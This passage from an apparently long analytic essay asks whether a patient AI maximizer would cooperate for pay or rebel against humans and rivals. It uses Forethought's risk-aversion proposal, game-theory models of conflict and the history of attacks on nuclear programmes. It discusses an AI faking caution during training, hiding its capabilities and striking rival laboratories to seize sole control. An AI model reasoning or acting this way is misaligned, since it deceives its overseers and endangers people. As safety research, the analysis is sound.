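| 99% | 95% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

The AI in the last column is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small. It values a guaranteed $1,000 about as much as an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. An AI that was too risk-averse would steal small sums if it was nearly sure to get away with it. With α above about 0.07, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

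An AI with this utility function doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and it is hard for a rival to recruit. If it thinks people have a 51% chance of paying $394 and a rival has at most a 50% chance of keeping its word, it will refuse the rival's offer, however large it is.

Small payments could also persuade it to weaken its position. Suppose people ask it to do research that would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the AI with α = 0.01 would accept $1.99.

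### Can training make an AI cautious?

A rational paperclip maximizer that knows each extra dollar buys the same number of paperclips can't be risk-averse about dollars. Forethought suggests that successful training would change what the AI ultimately wants, or how much it values each additional paperclip. The proposal is therefore a way to avoid creating a risk-neutral patient maximizer, but it wouldn't deter one that already exists.

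An AI that already had such a goal might pretend to be risk-averse during training and rebel afterwards. Forethought hopes to instil caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to do this. Trainers can reward caution easily because they can calculate which gamble the AI should choose, and many degrees of caution would be good enough. They could train an AI on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000. Early experiments suggest that caution carries over substantially, though imperfectly, from low stakes to astronomical ones, but no safe test can offer an AI a real opportunity to take over the world.

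AI models already show some caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four leading models became more risk-averse as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of that value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. GPT 5.6 Sol would give up nothing at the lowest stakes and about 8% at the highest, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral. The AIs in Forethought's examples are much more cautious. Even the less cautious one, with α at one in a million, would take a guaranteed $700,000 over an even chance of $20 million or nothing, giving up 93% of the average value.

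### What a patient AI would accept

Forethought converts the $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day by assuming the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An endless income of $39.40 a year is then worth $394 today. At a discount rate of 1%, about a cent a day would be enough. Without discounting, the calculation breaks down because any endless wage has an infinite present value. Taken literally, the utility function then gives every such wage the maximum utility of 1, so the AI would value a cent a century as much as $1,000 a day.

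But no employer can guarantee to pay forever. Suppose the AI doesn't discount, but expects a chance h each year that its wages will stop for good. If it earns y dollars a year until then, its expected utility is αy/(αy + h). Allowing for the chance that people never pay at all, it will cooperate if

y > (h/α) × q/(p − q)

If h is 1% a year and the other numbers stay the same, the wage is $50 a year, or about 14 cents a day. The proposal barely has to change, because the AI only needs the arrangement to last long enough to pay it several hundred dollars.

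This relies on utility levelling off as the AI's *lifetime* wealth grows. A patient AI might instead get less and less value from extra income within a year but add up the value of all its years without limit, so that ruling the universe for a billion years would be worth a billion times as much as ruling it for one. If its utility each year is 1 − e^(−0.01y), the AI would need about $394 a year to cooperate, even if the payments would never stop once they had started. If there is a 1% chance each year that they will stop for good, no wage is enough, because the AI can expect only about a century of income from cooperating, while seeking sole control gives it an even chance of ruling forever.

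| | Utility levels off with lifetime wealth | Utility levels off with each year's income |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 10%, wages never stop | $39 a year | $394 a year |
| No discounting, wages never stop | any wage | $394 a year |
| No discounting, 1% chance a year that wages stop for good | $50 a year | no wage is enough |

*All figures assume α = 0.01, a 50% chance of a successful rebellion that lasts forever, and a 51% chance that people pay at all.*

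Making an AI easily satisfied in any one year therefore doesn't make it safe if it is also perfectly patient. Its total utility over all time needs an upper limit low enough for a believable offer to get close to it.

Lump sums avoid the problem of endless wages. To an AI that doesn't discount and cares about lifetime wealth, $394 is worth the same today or in 1,000 years, provided it is equally likely to arrive. The AI that discounts at 10% would want $633 in five years instead of $394 today.

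However, a patient AI loses nothing by waiting, so it can collect a lump sum, spend it on paperclips and then rebel. By then it has no future payments to forfeit, and being richer hasn't made it more cautious. A single payment therefore works best for something the AI can't take back, such as revealing that it has the wrong goal. To keep it from rebelling, people must always have more to offer.

Designers might try to make the AI impatient as well as cautious. In one of Forethought's training methods, they pay the AI as it learns, using a formula whose discount rate they choose. Salamon had earlier suggested an AI that cared too much about the next second's reward to plan an escape. She also noted that this might fail, because the AI could tamper with its clock or devote itself to inventing a time machine.

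### When sharing is also a gamble

These calculations treat cooperation as a fairly safe choice. But for an agent with a dangerous rival, sharing the world is also risky, so caution might favour eliminating the rival.

Forethought examines a similar case. An AI with α = 0.01 values blue paperclips and hates red ones, and it faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear. Rebelling would halve that chance to 10%, because a successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe. Cooperating would leave it at 20%, but with a 51% chance that the AI could use its pay to make 394 blue paperclips. The chance of the catastrophe with no blue paperclips to partly offset it is therefore 9.8% if the AI cooperates, slightly below the 10% if it rebels. The AI cares so much more about avoiding this outcome than any other that it still cooperates.

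The result depends on the blue paperclips surviving. If the catastrophe is a victory by a rival that melts them down, the pay would do nothing to soften it, and the AI would rebel because doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A risk-averse agent will settle only if the settlement also protects it in the worst outcomes.

### An AI that is almost certain to win

Forethought concedes that the proposal won't deter an AI that is more confident of winning than of getting paid. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and only a 95% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough. Shulman allowed for the same exception in 2011. The exception is large here because the case for suppression mostly concerns an AI with a commanding lead.

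Forethought hopes to make deals before any AI reaches that point. An AI that will eventually be extremely powerful should still be less confident earlier in training, when an apparent opportunity to take control might be a test and monitors might be watching. People could pay it then to reveal its goals or help make its successors safe. But a patient AI that expected to become stronger could refuse such offers, accept ordinary wages and wait until its chance of success was higher than its chance of being paid.

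## Whether patience makes conflict more or less likely

Some people expect a patient maximizer to settle with its rivals, since it would have too much to lose by provoking a rival it will keep meeting. Others expect it to suppress them because it would gain more from a lasting victory. Game theorists have proved versions of both claims, and which one applies depends mainly on whether the loser of a fight can recover.

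### Patience as a reason to keep the peace

The best-known argument that patience favours peace is the folk theorem. It applies when the same players play the same game repeatedly, with no known last round, and can see what the others have done. If the players are patient enough (δ is close enough to 1), any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to can be sustained in equilibrium, round after round. The others would punish any player that deviated, and a patient player cares enough about later punishment to be deterred.

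In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, each side got 3,000 if neither attacked, 1,000 if both did and 5,000 if it attacked alone, so both attacked. Now suppose the game repeats every year. Each side leaves the other alone until the other attacks, and then attacks every year from then on. Peace is worth

3,000/(1 − δ)

to each side. Attacking brings 5,000 in the first year and 1,000 in every later year, which is worth

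5,000 + 1,000δ/(1 − δ)

Peace is worth at least as much as conflict when the discount factor, δ, is 1/2 or more. An agent that discounts the future at 5% a year has a δ of 0.95, well above that threshold, so it would keep the peace.

People in laboratories behave roughly like this. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) cites a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó in which subjects cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round was more likely. The "shadow of the future" is how much later rounds matter to present choices.

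The theorem shows only that peace is possible. Attacking every year is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, add that the strategies that sustain cooperation are fragile. After a breach, both sides would do better to forgive it than to carry out the punishment, and if they know this in advance, the threat of punishment deters them much less.

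### When the loser can't come back

A threat of punishment works only if the victim survives to carry it out. Suppose that an attack in the same game removes the victim for good. The attacker gets just 1,000 that year, because of the damage, but 5,000 in every later year. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth

1,000 + 5,000δ/(1 − δ)

which is more than peace is worth when δ is above 1/2. The players who were patient enough to keep the peace in the ordinary repeated game are now the ones who attack. Impatient players prefer peace, because the bad first year matters more to them than everything that follows.

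Economists find the same reversal among firms. In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2017) studies a few large firms that could keep prices high together or try to drive each other out of business. A bankrupt firm leaves the market permanently, and a firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which varies randomly over time. Under certain conditions, including that no new firms can enter, Wiseman proves an "anti-folk theorem": when firms are patient, no peaceful equilibrium exists. Every equilibrium begins with an immediate price war that lasts until one firm or none remains.

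Differences in patience between rivals may also affect how likely conflict is. Coloma's *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion* has two firms, and predation occurs when one is patient and the other isn't. If both are patient, the game has several equilibria and may become a war of attrition. A patient AI could be in the first situation if its main rivals were companies that plan only a few years ahead.

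### The cost of an armed peace

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) model why two rivals might fight even if each could deter the other indefinitely. The rivals compete every period for a prize worth V. While both exist, they must spend e₁ and e₂ on arms each period, because neither can trust a promise to disarm. If they fight, a fraction φ of that period's prize survives. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and needs no arms, while the loser gets nothing.

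Each side has already paid for this period's arms, so only later arming affects the choice. If they fight, the two sides together can expect

φV + δV/(1 − δ)

If they settle, they get

V + δ(V − e₁ − e₂)/(1 − δ)

Settlement is worth at least as much when

V(1 − φ) ≥ δ(e₁ + e₂)/(1 − δ)

The left side is the one-time destruction from a fight, and the right side is the present value of all the arms the rivals would buy in later periods if they stayed at peace. As δ approaches 1, the right side grows without limit, so any lasting spending on arms eventually outweighs the damage from a single fight.

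Comparing joint totals is enough because one side can give the other a share of the prize to keep the peace. Suppose the prize is 100 each period, each side spends 30 on arms, a fight destroys 30, the odds are even and δ is 0.5. Fighting is worth 85 to each side. To stop B from fighting, A would have to give it 57.5 each period. A would keep 42.5 a period, for a total value of only 55 after buying arms, so it would rather fight. The odds of winning affect the size of B's share but not whether peace is possible, so a lopsided contest is no safer than an even one if it involves the same arms spending and destruction.

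In terms of the discount rate, δ/(1 − δ) is simply 1/r. The rivals settle if the loss from fighting is at least (e₁ + e₂)/r. McBride and Skaperdas note that countries spent about 2.5% of GDP on their militaries on average in 2007. If two rivals had to spend that fraction of their output for ever, the table shows the largest one-off loss they would accept to be rid of the expense. (In the original model, a fight can't destroy more than one period's prize, but the comparison works the same way for bigger losses.)

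| Discount rate (r) | Largest loss worth accepting to end the arming |
|---|---|
| 5% | half a year's output |
| 1% | 2.5 years' output |
| 0.1% | 25 years' output |
| approaching 0 | no limit |

Patient agents also attack in Fearon's 1995 model, but only when a rival is growing stronger. Here, a patient agent has a reason to fight even if the two sides are identical and remain so, and even if it is in no danger of losing control.

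Patience can also increase spending on arms. When rivals choose how much to spend, each spends more as δ rises, because the winner gains a longer and more valuable future. If a fight would destroy half of one period's output, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the amount each side wants to spend. With the most effective weapons the model allows, that amount rises from 2.4 to 4.9 times the whole prize for a period. Few rivals could afford this, and McBride and Skaperdas accept that lack of money might prevent some wars. They also mention rebel groups that raised funds by selling the rights to minerals they had not yet captured.

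Armed peace is more likely in a version of the model where total victory takes several battles, because eliminating the opponent takes longer. But peace isn't guaranteed, since winning is still the only way to stop paying for arms. A rival might likewise have to defeat an AI with copies in many places several times before eliminating it.

The argument doesn't need an endless future either. In a 2000 paper, *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas showed how war can break out in a model with a fixed end. War again became more likely as the rivals gave more weight to the future.

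The political scientist Robert Powell reached a similar conclusion about states. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modelled two states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and the things they value, and decide whether to attack. He found that under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which neither ever attacks. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes two reasons peace can fail. One is a large and rapid shift in power, which he thinks explains preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory. The other is that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy for ever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it.

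In Powell's account, war can start even when neither side misjudges the other. He points out that by 1939 Britain had become more confident that it understood Hitler's aims, and that it went to war because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Better information about a rival AI could likewise make war more likely, if it showed that living with the rival would mean giving up a great deal.

### A laboratory test

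McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, a computer paired two subjects and told them the chance that the match would continue after each round (δ). The subjects then chose once between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. The experiment used the numbers from the example above: a prize of 100, arming costs of 30 each and a loss of 30 from fighting.

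If both chose to split, each got 20 per round, which was half the prize minus the arming cost. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser paid 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. Fighting therefore yielded an average of 5 in the first round and 50 in each later one. With a continuation probability of 0.5, a match would last one further round on average, so fighting was worth 5 + 50 = 55. With a probability of 0.75, it would last three further rounds on average, so fighting was worth 5 + 150 = 155. A subject who cared only about average winnings would switch from splitting to flipping when the probability passed 1/3.

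| Continuation probability | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Subjects fought far more often when the match might continue. But when the probability of continuing rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of choices to fight rose by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33), even though the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. Results also differed across the three sessions. From the lowest probability to the highest, subjects chose to fight 22%, 51% and 73% of the time when they met the probabilities in rising order, and 35%, 59% and 57% of the time when they met them in falling order. In the third session, where subjects went through both orders, the figures were 26%, 71% and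 68%.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), a preliminary draft written after the sessions, hypothesized that conflict would also rise between 0.5 and 0.75, and called the evidence for this mixed. The published version makes no prediction about that step. It explains that at 0.75 everyone except extremely cautious subjects should fight, whereas at 0.5 fairly cautious subjects might still settle. The data therefore support a jump in conflict somewhere between no future and a short one, but give little support to the idea that each further increase in patience produces more conflict.

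Over half the subjects, 39 of the 72, fought more often at both positive continuation probabilities than when the match could not continue. Understanding the incentive seems to have mattered, since 67% of the 52 who could explain afterwards why a longer match made flipping more attractive behaved this way, compared with 20% of the others. An AI would presumably understand it. The experiment is less informative about whether rivals could find a way to avoid the arming costs, because subjects couldn't negotiate, disarm or change their minds, and a pair that settled in the first round went on paying for arms until the match ended.

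Repeated contact can reduce fighting when players have more freedom. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014) let subjects divide their effort between producing things and taking them from each other. Subjects who met repeatedly put much less effort into taking, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a violent start. To stop, players had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up chances to take a defeated opponent's resources. Such gestures are possible only when players can survive a defeat. An AI that expected a single defeat to be permanent would have much more to fear from making itself vulnerable.

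### Patience makes bargaining harder

Patience may delay an agreement even when rivals can enforce it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce the one they choose. Each state prefers a different deal, and both are worse off while they hold out.

Patience makes deals easier to enforce, as one would expect from the folk theorem. A cheater gains only until the other side notices, so enforcement depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time detection takes. Other things being equal, agents that discount at 0.1% a year could therefore enforce a deal with a detection delay 50 times as long as agents that discount at 5%. This might make secret AI projects less of an obstacle to a treaty, but only if the cheated side could still retaliate when it found out, which it couldn't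 do if the secret project had already produced an unbeatable system.

Patient states find it harder to reach an agreement because each values a better deal more and loses less by waiting for it. In one of Fearon's examples, states that discount at 10% a year take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. The delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so at 0.1% they would take a century. In another of his examples, neither side knows how much the deadlock harms the other, and the average delay is roughly 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate, or about 1,000 years at 0.1%.

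A century of deadlock may not seem wasteful to a patient AI. If it discounts the future by 0.1% a year, a century accounts for about 9% of the future's discounted value, the same share as a single year at the 10% rate in Fearon's example with known costs. The greater danger is what might happen in the meantime, such as a sudden change in the balance of power or the arrival of another rival.

Deadlines help negotiators reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. Two patient AIs would have few natural deadlines, though a third project close to success might give them one.

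Fearon cautions that long delays are not inevitable. His model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between the two. In models where the parties can propose any division and know each other's position, they typically agree at once, however patient they are. When they have private information, only some equilibria involve very long delays. Two AIs bargaining over divisible resources might therefore settle quickly if they could inspect each other, as Clifton suggested they might.

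### Permanent damage and binding agreements

Several assumptions behind the prediction of war may not hold for AIs. One is that a fight does all its damage in one period, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model. Some damage could be permanent. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of all output from then on, while peace means spending a fraction a of output on arms for ever. A perfectly patient agent then prefers peace whenever d is greater than a. With arms at 2.5% of output, a war that permanently destroyed 3% would be worse than an endless arms race. An agent that discounted at 5% would also prefer peace, because both losses last for ever and patience increases their weight equally. For a risk-neutral agent, a 3% chance that the war would leave no winner is as bad as a permanent 3% loss of output.

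The arms bill might also shrink. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a strong advantage, attacking is difficult and deterrence is cheap. If technology moved in that direction and an arms bill of 2.5% of annual output fell by 5% every year, its total over all future time would be half a year's output. Even an agent with unlimited patience would refuse to fight a war that destroyed more than that.

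The assumption most open to doubt is that rivals can't make a binding deal about arms. McBride and Skaperdas consider it realistic for most states, since complete disarmament has been very rare. But they also expect agents that value the future to invest more in courts, checks and other institutions that enforce long-term agreements. AIs might have other options, such as inspecting each other's code or building a joint successor.

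A patient agent can't tolerate paying for arms for ever, but it can end the expense through either a war or a reliable treaty. One-off losses hardly matter to it, so it should compare the permanent losses from each option. If inspections would take 0.1% of output each year and a war had a 1% chance of leaving nobody in control, the treaty would be the better choice, and greater patience would strengthen the motive to negotiate.

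A patient agent could also try a treaty first and fight later if the treaty failed. It would lose very little by waiting as long as its odds of winning stayed the same, so an immediate war is hard to justify between AIs whose relative strength is stable. If one of them is growing quickly, the other could lose a great deal by waiting, as in Powell's account of rapid shifts in power.

### If new rivals keep appearing

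In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the winner never faces another challenger, so it can stop spending on arms. An AI that defeated its only competitor might still face new ones, so it could stop spending on arms only if it could also keep newcomers out.

Suppose that the winner has to spend g each year on preventing new rivals. Victory then saves only e₁ + e₂ − g a year, and settlement is at least as good when

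V(1 − φ) ≥ δ(e₁ + e₂ − g)/(1 − δ)

If arms take 2.5% of output and guarding against newcomers after a victory takes 2%, an agent that discounts at 0.1% would accept a war that destroyed up to five years' output, compared with 25 years' if no guarding were needed. If guarding cost as much as arms, victory would save nothing, and even a perfectly patient agent would settle. This assumes that rivals at peace can keep newcomers out at no extra cost, perhaps with the arms they already have. If they also needed a separate guard, that cost would be the same with or without a war, so victory would again save the full cost of arms.

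An agent that can't keep newcomers out may have to fight them one after another. If a new rival appeared every 20 years and the agent won 90% of its fights, it could expect to last about 200 years. That would be a poor result for an agent that cares about the whole future, even though it would probably win each fight. It would do better to find a lasting arrangement with its rivals, if later arrivals could join without upsetting it.

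Wiseman's work on firms similarly suggests that patient firms may find it easier to cooperate when new firms can enter the market. This is probably because a firm gains less from ruining its competitors if others can take their place. The number of competitors doesn't explain the difference, because the anti-folk theorem holds for more than two firms.

In a model in the appendix to McBride and Skaperdas's 2009 draft, a victory can deter newcomers instead. The same defendant faces a new claimant in every period and can either pay each one or go to court. Winning in court improves the defendant's odds against later claimants so much that they don't sue. The more the defendant cares about the future, the more willing it is to go to court. But losing encourages later claimants, and the benefit of winning comes entirely from the challenges it prevents. An AI's victory over one competitor might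 discourage laboratories from building another, or it might convince them that they urgently need their own.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI that beat its rival would also control the chips and expertise needed to build another one. If it did, Wiseman's condition that no new rivals can enter would roughly hold, and patience would favour fighting unless the rivals could make a binding deal. If it didn't, a war between two AIs might let others build a new rival, because neither side could watch every laboratory while defending its own data centres.

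## What states with a technological lead have done to rivals

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A Soviet bomb was an obvious danger, and the Soviet Union would be easier to stop before it had one. American leaders proposed an international authority to control nuclear technology, but when Stalin refused, they did not use force to keep their monopoly. States are the closest historical match for the powerful, wary agents in the argument for suppressing rivals, although states are less patient and much less united.

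### The American nuclear monopoly

In *Decisive strategic advantage*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. Or it could have offered to give up the monopoly in return for a stronger United Nations, with no vetoes and the power to stop anyone else from building the bomb.

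The United States proposed a version of the second approach, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. An international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Accepting it would also have meant giving up a source of future strength.

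The same mistrust lasted for decades. At a summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

Some prominent thinkers wanted the United States to attack, or threaten to attack, while it still had the advantage. Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and John von Neumann, who helped create game theory. The idea also spread among military planners. But striking first went against a powerful American ideal, and the historian Gentile writes that leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it.

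Public discussion continued after the monopoly ended. According to Time's *Background For War*, the Secretary of the Navy said that the country should consider "a war of aggression for peace", and the Air Force suspended a general who had offered to carry out an attack. President Truman stopped officials from talking this way.

An American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union might not have worked, because the American arsenal was small at first and the Soviet army was large. In the 2014 discussion in KatjaGrace, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few more cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

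A third reader doubted that the United States would have attacked even with a 50% chance of global supremacy, if failure meant its own destruction. A patient maximizer might well have taken that gamble, since in the earlier model it would accept much worse odds.

### What holds human leaders back

Bostrom lists several reasons why people with a decisive lead might not use it to take over the world. One is that, for most people and governments, extra resources are worth less the more they already have. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. On average, that gamble would leave it with the same amount of territory, so a risk-neutral patient maximizer would take it if the chance rose to 11%.

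Unlike a patient maximizer, people are also restrained by rules that have nothing to do with maximizing. They may stop once a result is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and leaders often seem to be playing a social role rather than pursuing a goal.

Uncertainty is harder to escape. Successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people wary of drastic steps they can't reverse. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see its situation more clearly, but intelligence alone wouldn't reveal a well-hidden laboratory. A patient agent could, however, keep up a long search more easily than a president could.

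Human conspirators must also worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people in which 60 could seize power and exclude the other 40. But 35 of the 60 could then exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone in the original group might therefore prefer to keep the existing rules. A unified AI would not have this problem, though one that relied on human staff or on copies with different goals might.

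The last restraint is the harm an attack would cause. Even during the monopoly, conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable human, economic and political damage. Bostrom points out that a much larger lead could reduce this harm. A country that could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find a first strike far more tempting. A patient maximizer would care about human deaths only if they affected its output, and about physical damage mainly if it was permanent. Harm and uncertainty could still deter it, but less so as its lead grew.

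People with a large lead have sometimes used it ruthlessly. One reader in KatjaGrace cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire in the Americas with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers replied that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies also helped them. These conquests are evidence that a small force can win with technology and allies, but not good evidence that states use a lead to suppress rivals, because the Spaniards were seeking wealth and territory and neither empire was about to threaten Spain.

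### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been more willing to consider force against weaker countries that were trying to build the bomb. Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks, or plans to attack, the nuclear programmes of ten countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. The table also includes the 2025 strikes on Iran.

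| Country with the programme | Who attacked or seriously considered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; the United States, 1991 and later | Attacked |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984; Israel and the United States, 2025 | Attacked |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | Attacked |
| China | The United States, early 1960s | Did not attack |
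| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Did not attack |
| South Africa | The Soviet Union, 1970s | Sought American help, but did not attack |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–87 | Approved a strike, then called it off |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | Did not attack |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; the United States, 1994 | Did not attack |

All six countries that escaped attack now have nuclear weapons or, in South Africa's case, once did. Germany, Iraq and Syria were attacked and never built any. That doesn't prove the attacks worked, because Germany and Iraq also lost major wars. Attackers also prefer targets they can destroy, and Iraq's program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main site.

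*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann) counts 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Only Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria came in peacetime, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). Wartime attacks are weaker evidence that a country wanted to stop a future rival, because it might have bombed the same sites anyway. Iraq, for example, hit an Iranian nuclear power station during a broad campaign against economic and industrial targets.

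In a larger statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a plan as serious if, for instance, a leader had authorized force or asked another country to help. Three conditions made an attack or a serious plan more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and conflicting foreign-policy interests.

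States do not treat every potential nuclear power as a threat. Fuhrmann points out that it is unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. A paperclip maximizer would have fewer allies, because its goal conflicts with almost any other goal.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. Yet American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India feared condemnation if it attacked Pakistan. The statistics count serious plans together with actual attacks, so these worries may deter leaders from launching a strike even if they do little to deter planning.

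The case of Iran shows how quickly a country's willingness to attack can change. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024. In June 2025, Israel began an air offensive against Iran, and the United States joined in. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the offensive Israel's most ambitious ever.

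The attackers struck Iran without waiting for proof that it was building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that it wasn't. But talks had stalled, and CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* suggests that American officials feared they were losing their chance to prevent an Iranian bomb. An AI might likewise attack a laboratory because of what the laboratory could build, regardless of what its staff intended to build.

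*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran's security declined from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. The Rising Powers Initiative compared many countries and similarly found that the risk of attack rises as a country approaches the bomb and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for countries that never tried. This supports the premise that a rival is most vulnerable before it is finished, which gives every unfinished rival a reason to hide.

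### Delaying a rival or stopping it for good

Attacks have usually delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. President Trump said the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's programme, but Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reported early assessments that they might have set it back by only months. The war resumed in 2026.

Even a successful raid can backfire. The Iraqi reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981 was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and the attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

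Delay solves much less of the problem for a patient agent than for an impatient one. In the earlier model, suppose a strike removes all danger from a rival for ten years, after which the 1% yearly hazard returns. For an agent that discounts at 5% a year, the strike raises the value of its future from 16.7 units to 18.0, out of a possible 20. For an agent that discounts at 0.1%, it raises the value from 91 to 100, out of a possible 1,000. The patient agent would benefit from the extra decade but would still have strong reasons to look for a permanent solution.

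A permanent solution would also have to deal with the people who know how to rebuild. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. States have bombed fewer programmes than that, so counting only air strikes understates how often states try to suppress rivals.

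### Attacks by the side that is falling behind

The weaker side sometimes attacks first. Fearon showed that a commitment problem can lead a declining side to do this. *Rationalist Experiments on War*, a laboratory study, found that commitment problems sharply increased conflict, and checked the result against Japan's decisions in 1941. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer and had far greater industrial capacity. Japanese leaders could expect their position to worsen the longer they waited, and they attacked in December.

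Some writers expect a similar danger if one country comes close to building a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those fail. The threat is supposed to discourage such bids.

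In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same danger to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival, and they have nuclear weapons. They might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear war. They would have to act before the project was finished, because a decisive advantage would by definition make later deterrence impossible.

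A state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely because such a project would be so large. In 2014, Bostrom thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. But he thought a government could track the leading projects much more easily than it could stop all the small ones.

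Whether states should race to build AGI also depends on what they would gain by racing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so both race. They reject this argument because a race would increase the risks of war and of losing control of the AI, and because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers.

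If those risks reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. With these illustrative numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that inspections could give each side the confidence it needs. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI.

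An AI that openly sought a decisive lead would give states the same reason to attack its data centres, so it would have another reason to hide its capabilities.

### From states to a single agent

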